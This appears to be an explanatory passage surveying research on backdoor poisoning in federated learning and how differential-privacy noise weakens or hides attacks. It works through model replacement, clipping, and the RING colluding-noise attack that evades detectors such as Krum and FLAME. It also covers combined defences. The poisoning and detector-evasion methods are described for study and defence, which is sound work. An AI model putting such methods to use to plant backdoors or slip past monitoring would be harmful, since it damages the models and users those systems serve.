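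Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who introduced model replacement, also tested it against central DP. They trained a next-word model with 1,000 clients per round, clipped each update and added Gaussian noise to the average. The attackers knew the clipping bound, because the server sends it to every client, and scaled their updates to fit inside it. The attack remained effective when attackers made up at least 5% of the clients in a round (50 of 1,000).

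Clipping hindered the attackers more than noise did. Five of the ten backdoor sentences needed updates longer than the clipping bound of 15. Noise of 0.1 on each weight, about 30 times the amount in McMahan's main run, still left the backdoor with a success rate of 25%. The limit of kS/m from the previous section helps explain this. Fifty attackers can together move the average by 50 · 15 / 1,000 = 0.75, which is 7.5 times the noise in the direction they push. Tighter clipping and stronger noise stopped the backdoor but also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, which the paper shows only in a plot.

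Some backdoors fit under a clipping bound more easily than others. An update that trained the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" had a length of 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" halved the length to 26.7, while replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. An attacker who can choose the sentence can pick one that needs only a small update.

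Sun, Kairouz and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They trained a model on handwritten digits from 3,383 people in the EMNIST dataset, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s by 30 chosen writers as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of these digits, so their training worked against the backdoor. One dishonest client took part in every round and knew the clipping bound.

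In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A bound of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged and stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A bound of 5 only weakened the attack, and adding a little noise weakened it further. Sun and colleagues called this combination "weak" differential privacy because they chose the noise to limit the attack, not to provide a meaningful privacy guarantee. They also warned that a better attack might exist, such as one planned over several rounds.

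### Do real privacy guarantees do better?

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, repeated this kind of test with enough noise to give a privacy guarantee. The EMNIST test had 2,400 clients, 24 of whom took part in each round, and the attacker used a single white pixel to make the model read any digit as 0. The CIFAR-10 test had 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round, and the attacker tried to make the model classify red cars as cats. One attacker took part in each of the 300 rounds. Where the table gives two settings, the first is for EMNIST and the second for CIFAR-10.

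| Defence | EMNIST, backdoor success | EMNIST, ordinary accuracy | CIFAR-10, backdoor success | CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% | 90% | 84% |
| Clipping at 5 or 10 | 37% | about 90% | 26% | No loss reported |
| Clipping at 3 | 7% | about 90% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Clipping at 5 or 10, with weak noise | 16% | about 90% | 14% | Not stated |
| Local DP, ε = 3 or 2.5 | 10% | 62% | 10% | 67% |
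| Local DP, ε = 7.5 or 7 | 47% | 82% | 43% | 79% |
| Central DP, ε = 3 or 2.8 | 6% | 78% | 8% | 78% |
| Central DP, ε = 8 or 6 | 38% | 83% | 48% | 82% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that local and central DP both defend better than clipping or weak noise. On EMNIST, this conclusion depends on comparing DP with clipping at a bound of 5. Clipping at 3 stopped the attack almost as well as central DP at ε = 3 and reduced accuracy far less. At the larger values of ε, DP did no better than clipping alone on EMNIST and clearly worse on CIFAR-10. The results for local and central DP are hard to compare because, in this study, an ε of 3 protects one record under local DP and a whole client under central DP.

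The text experiments were less encouraging. On a set of tweets labelled positive or negative, central DP at ε = 2.2 cut the backdoor's success rate from 95% to 15%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 80% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. On Reddit posts, central DP at ε = 1.2 cut the success rates of three backdoors from about 80% to between 39% and 50%, while the model's next-word accuracy fell from 19% to 16%.

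More attackers made every defence less effective. When all 100 EMNIST clients took part in every round and ten were dishonest, central DP at ε = 3 reduced backdoor success from 67% to 20% but also lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. With 50 dishonest clients, clipping alone reduced success from 98% to 47%.

Weak noise may be enough to hinder a backdoor while doing little for privacy. Naseri and colleagues also ran Nasr's active membership attack, in which a client raises the loss on a record. On CIFAR-100, where guessing would be 50% accurate, the attack was 75% accurate without a defence, 71% with weak noise and 52% with central DP at ε = 5.8. An operator that tunes its noise only against backdoors could therefore leave its clients exposed to membership attacks.

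### Attackers who leave out their noise

Dishonest clients can leave out noise they are supposed to add themselves, though they cannot avoid noise the server adds. When Naseri and colleagues let the attackers do this, the backdoor succeeded more often than with no differential privacy. They attribute this to clipping and noise, which restrict what honest clients can learn, while an attacker that trains without them has more influence on the average.

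*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of attacker directly. The main experiments had 120 clients, with 30 in each round. Honest clients used DP-SGD with a sample-level guarantee of ε = 5. Attackers added a white square to half of their images and changed the labels. The table shows the attack success rate on MNIST with no other defence.

| Dishonest clients out of 30 | Attackers add the required noise | Attackers leave it out |
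|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.9% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 96.6% | almost 100% |

Local noise hinders two attackers who follow the rules, but hardly affects six. Averaging 30 updates divides independent noise by √30, or about 5.5. It divides a push shared by two attackers by 15, but one shared by six attackers by only 5. The push from six attackers therefore stands out from the noise slightly more in the average than in any one update.

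Stronger noise helped somewhat. At ε = 1, six attackers who added the required noise succeeded 77.3% of the time, but the model's ordinary accuracy fell from 89% to 79%. Six attackers who left out their noise still succeeded 99.7% of the time.

### Why noise hides attackers from the server

A server that sees individual updates can look for suspicious ones before averaging. Krum keeps the update closest to its neighbours, and a variant keeps several updates and discards the most distant. FLAME groups updates by direction, removes outliers, clips the rest to their median length and adds a little noise. FreqFed treats each update as a signal, breaks it down into frequencies and groups updates by their most important frequencies. All three assume that malicious updates look different from honest ones.

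Noise can hide the difference between honest and malicious updates. If a model has a million weights and each client adds noise of 0.1 to every weight, the noise in one update has a length of about 100. Two honest updates that were identical before the noise end up about 141.4 apart, while an honest and a malicious update that were 4 apart end up about 141.5 apart. These distances vary by about 0.1 by chance, so the server cannot tell which pair contains the attacker.

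Li and colleagues observed this effect on MNIST. Without noise, the attackers' updates were close to each other and clearly separate from the honest ones. When everyone added noise, the distances within honest, malicious and mixed pairs of updates overlapped, and all the updates pointed in almost unrelated directions.

The problem gets worse as models grow. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, studied the condition that researchers use to prove that an aggregation rule withstands arbitrary false updates. The honest gradients must not vary too much compared with the length of the true gradient. Once clients add noise, the condition becomes

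√(V + d · s²) / ‖∇Q‖ ≤ k

where V is the variance of the honest gradients before noise, d is the number of weights, s is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight, and ‖∇Q‖ is the length of the true gradient. The constant k depends on the aggregation rule and becomes smaller as the share of dishonest clients rises.

The noise contributes s√d, which grows with the model's size, while the length of the true gradient stays below a fixed bound. A client can reduce s by using larger batches, because each record then has less effect on the average gradient. To satisfy the condition, either the batch size must grow in proportion to √d or the share of dishonest clients must shrink. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, Guerraoui and colleagues calculate that each client would need batches of more than 5,000 records. That might be feasible for a large hospital but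 not for a phone with a few hundred examples.

A defence that fails this condition may still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Guerraoui and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment with a tiny model of 69 weights that detects phishing websites. Five of the 11 clients were dishonest, and the server used MDA, a rule that averages the most tightly grouped updates. With batches of 10, noise alone disrupted training. With batches of 50, training withstood the noise or the attack alone, but the two together noticeably weakened MDA's protection. With batches of 500, training withstood both at once. The researchers describe the conflict as an antagonism rather than a strict impossibility.

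Kerkouche, Ács and Castelluccia (2020), in *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings*, found a similar conflict in a system based on voting. Each client reports only whether each weight should go up or down, and the server follows the majority, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a larger update. The system resisted backdoors and sabotage better than ordinary averaging. A version with user-level DP was about as accurate but less resistant to attack. Kerkouche and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which they say hid the attacks.

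Noise can also make a close vote easier to overturn. Suppose 60 of 100 clients vote to raise a weight and 40 vote to lower it. If eight attackers among the 60 switch sides, the result is 52 to 48 and the weight still goes up. Now suppose the server receives only the margin, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20. The weight goes down 16% of the time if nobody switches and 42% of the time if the eight attackers do.

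These results are compatible with those of Naseri and colleagues, who compared noise with other defences and with no defence. Noise can weaken a backdoor in an unprotected system but undermine a system that relies on finding outliers or counting votes. Li and colleagues also cite earlier research on collecting statistics under local DP, in which attackers distorted the totals by deliberately choosing their supposedly noisy reports. False reports can pass as genuine because honest ones are so noisy.

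### False noise that cancels in the sum

An attacker who adds noise is harder to detect but has a weaker effect, while one who leaves it out has a stronger effect but may be easier to detect. Li and colleagues designed an attack called RING to avoid this trade-off. It requires at least two dishonest clients in the same round. Each of the m attackers draws random noise zⱼ, and they subtract the average of all their draws from each one:

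ζⱼ = zⱼ − (z₁ + … + zₘ) / m

Each attacker then adds its own ζⱼ to its malicious update. Each ζⱼ alone looks like ordinary noise, but they sum to zero.

For example, suppose four attackers each want to push a weight by +2 and draw 5, −3, 2 and 0. Subtracting the average draw, 1, from each gives perturbations of 4, −4, 1 and −1. The attackers send 6, −2, 3 and 1, which look unrelated but sum to 8, the same total as without noise.

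The table shows success rates on MNIST when six of the 30 clients were dishonest and ε was 5. DeepSight compares how the submitted models behave, MESAS combines six statistical tests, and FLShield has other clients vote on each update. A success rate near 10% probably means the backdoor failed, since about a tenth of the digits belong to any given class.

| Defence | Attackers add ordinary noise | Attackers leave out noise | Attackers use RING |
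|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSight | 95.6% | 10.7% | 100.0% |
| FLAME | 69.3% | 11.4% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 77.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| FreqFed | 12.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MESAS | 79.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| FLShield | 82.2% | 91.9% | 100.0% |

DeepSight and FLAME caught almost all the attackers who left out their noise, whereas Krum kept 98% of their updates and only 42% of the honest ones. Krum favours updates that are close to their nearest neighbours. In the million-weight example, the noiseless attackers' updates would be very close to each other and about 100 away from any honest update, while honest updates would be about 141 from each other, so Krum would favour the attackers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found a similar weakness without added noise. In a round of 1,000 clients, attackers who made up a tiny fraction of the total had a high chance of getting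 Krum to choose their model, because honest updates were widely scattered.

Across four datasets and the six defences, RING succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added ordinary noise and 51.9% for those who added none. It did not reduce the model's ordinary accuracy. If the server discards some of the attackers' updates, the perturbations no longer cancel completely, but this does not undo the attack. According to the paper's formula, when the server discards two of the four updates in a RING group, the remaining noise has only about 38% of the variance that ordinary noise would have.

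RING is easier to detect with only two attackers, because their perturbations are exact opposites. In a two-attacker test on MNIST, MESAS kept only 5% of the attackers' updates, and the attack's success rate was 3.9%. With four attackers, the success rate rose to 93.5%.

### Where the attack works less well

The results depend heavily on how much noise the honest clients add. FreqFed held compliant attackers to a 12% success rate on MNIST at ε = 5, but the rate rose to 61% when stronger noise reduced ε to 1, and to 86% when the clipping bound was 20 instead of 10, which also calls for more noise. FreqFed's success at the standard setting is therefore an exception to the claim that noise hides attackers, but it did not extend to these noisier settings.

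Weaker noise hides attackers less well. At ε = 10, FLAME held the success rates of all three kinds of attacker to between 11% and 13% on MNIST, while ordinary accuracy stayed between 89% and 92%. This was the defender's best result in the paper's MNIST tests, although the privacy guarantee is weak. On tweets, however, RING succeeded almost every time against FLAME at the same ε.

The harder tasks are less informative about backdoors in models that people would want to use, because the models tested were poor even at ordinary classification. Li and colleagues chose ε = 20 for the CIFAR datasets to preserve accuracy, which guarantees almost no privacy. Even so, the CIFAR-10 models in several follow-up tests classified only about 26% to 36% of images correctly with no additional defence. The two-class models for tweets classified about 51% to 67% correctly.

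RING's results also depended on the type of backdoor. When the attackers divided the trigger pattern among themselves, RING reached only 33% on MNIST at ε = 1 with no other defence. With Neurotoxin, which hides a backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change, RING reached 98%, compared with 28% for Neurotoxin with ordinary noise.

In most of these tests, a fifth of the clients in each round were dishonest. When the server chose clients at random and 5% of the whole group were dishonest, about half of the rounds included two or more attackers. RING's success on MNIST at ε = 1 then ranged from 21% to 72%, depending on the defence. With 10% dishonest clients, the range was 81% to 98%. An attacker with a few phones among millions would rarely have two in the same round, but a group of colluding hospitals could attack in every round.

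Secure aggregation makes the attacker's task simpler because it prevents the inspection of individual updates or the models they produce, which all six defences rely on. Dishonest clients could then leave out their noise without the server noticing, and would not need RING.

None of this contradicts the certificates that rely on an honest server to clip every update and add the noise. In Li's experiments, the clients add the noise themselves, and only at sample level. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if the server adds all the noise, there is no client noise for RING to imitate.

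When central noise was added on top of the clients' own noise, at a central ε of about 4.3, RING's success on MNIST fell from 99.9% to 42.5%. But the model's accuracy also fell, from 88.2% to 11.2%, which is about what it would get by giving every image the same label. Honest updates carried both kinds of noise, so the test does not show how well central noise would work alone.

Another possible defence is a strict deadline, since attackers need time to coordinate. Li and colleagues estimate that an honest client would take about 5.9 seconds to train and reply over a fast connection, and an attacker 6.7 seconds. Real clients' speeds vary by far more than this gap, so the deadline would mostly exclude honest clients with slow devices.

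### Combining defences

One way to reduce the conflict is to look for attackers before adding the noise. DP-BREM, which Gu, Li and Xiong published in 2025, does this for small groups of organisations. The server keeps a running average of each client's updates, called client momentum. Averaging shrinks the random differences between an honest client's batches, but an attacker's repeated push remains. The server limits the influence of unusual averages, combines all the averages, and then adds noise to protect individual records.

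The method depends on clients returning often enough to build up a history, which suits hospitals but not phones. A hospital with unusual patients may also differ from the others in every round, so its history could make it look like an attacker. The basic version needs a server that clients trust with their updates. A second version, DP-BREM+, avoids the need for that trust by using secure aggregation techniques and having the clients generate the noise jointly, but this requires more elaborate cryptography. Li and colleagues did not test RING against either version.

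*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines defences in another way. It classifies attacks by the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Outlier detection and robust aggregation work best when this distance is large, while removal methods, which retrain the combined model on a small set of clean data, work best when it is small. An attacker can get past either kind of defence by choosing a distance at which it is weak.

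Suppose outlier detection catches any attack at a distance above 5, and retraining removes any backdoor from an attack at a distance below 3. Attacks between 3 and 5 can then evade both defences. If better retraining can remove backdoors up to a distance of 6, the two defences together cover every distance. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that a suitable pair of defences can overlap in this way.

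In one set of experiments, the attacker knew the defence, its settings and every honest update before sending its own. Attacks tailored to each defence broke 13 existing ones, including Krum and FLAME, with at most four dishonest clients out of 20, and in some cases with just one. FLAME already combines outlier removal with clipping and noise, so combining defences is not enough if they all share the same weakness. Three new combinations, which add retraining to Krum, FLAME or a rule called Multi-Metrics, withstood every attack tested.

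At most eight of the 20 clients in the tests were dishonest. The server also had clean data, which the researchers suggest should be about 1% to 4% of the total. On CIFAR-10, for example, it had 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than an average client. A group of hospitals might be able to agree on such a set, but a clean set of private phone messages is harder to obtain. Like the six defences above, the combination does not work with ordinary secure aggregation.

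Noise from clients would probably widen the gap between the two kinds of defence. The noise doesn't change the average distance between malicious and honest updates, but it makes that distance harder to measure, so outlier detection would miss larger attacks. The retraining step would then have to remove stronger backdoors. Retraining still has one advantage against RING, because it works on the combined model and doesn't need to identify dishonest clients.
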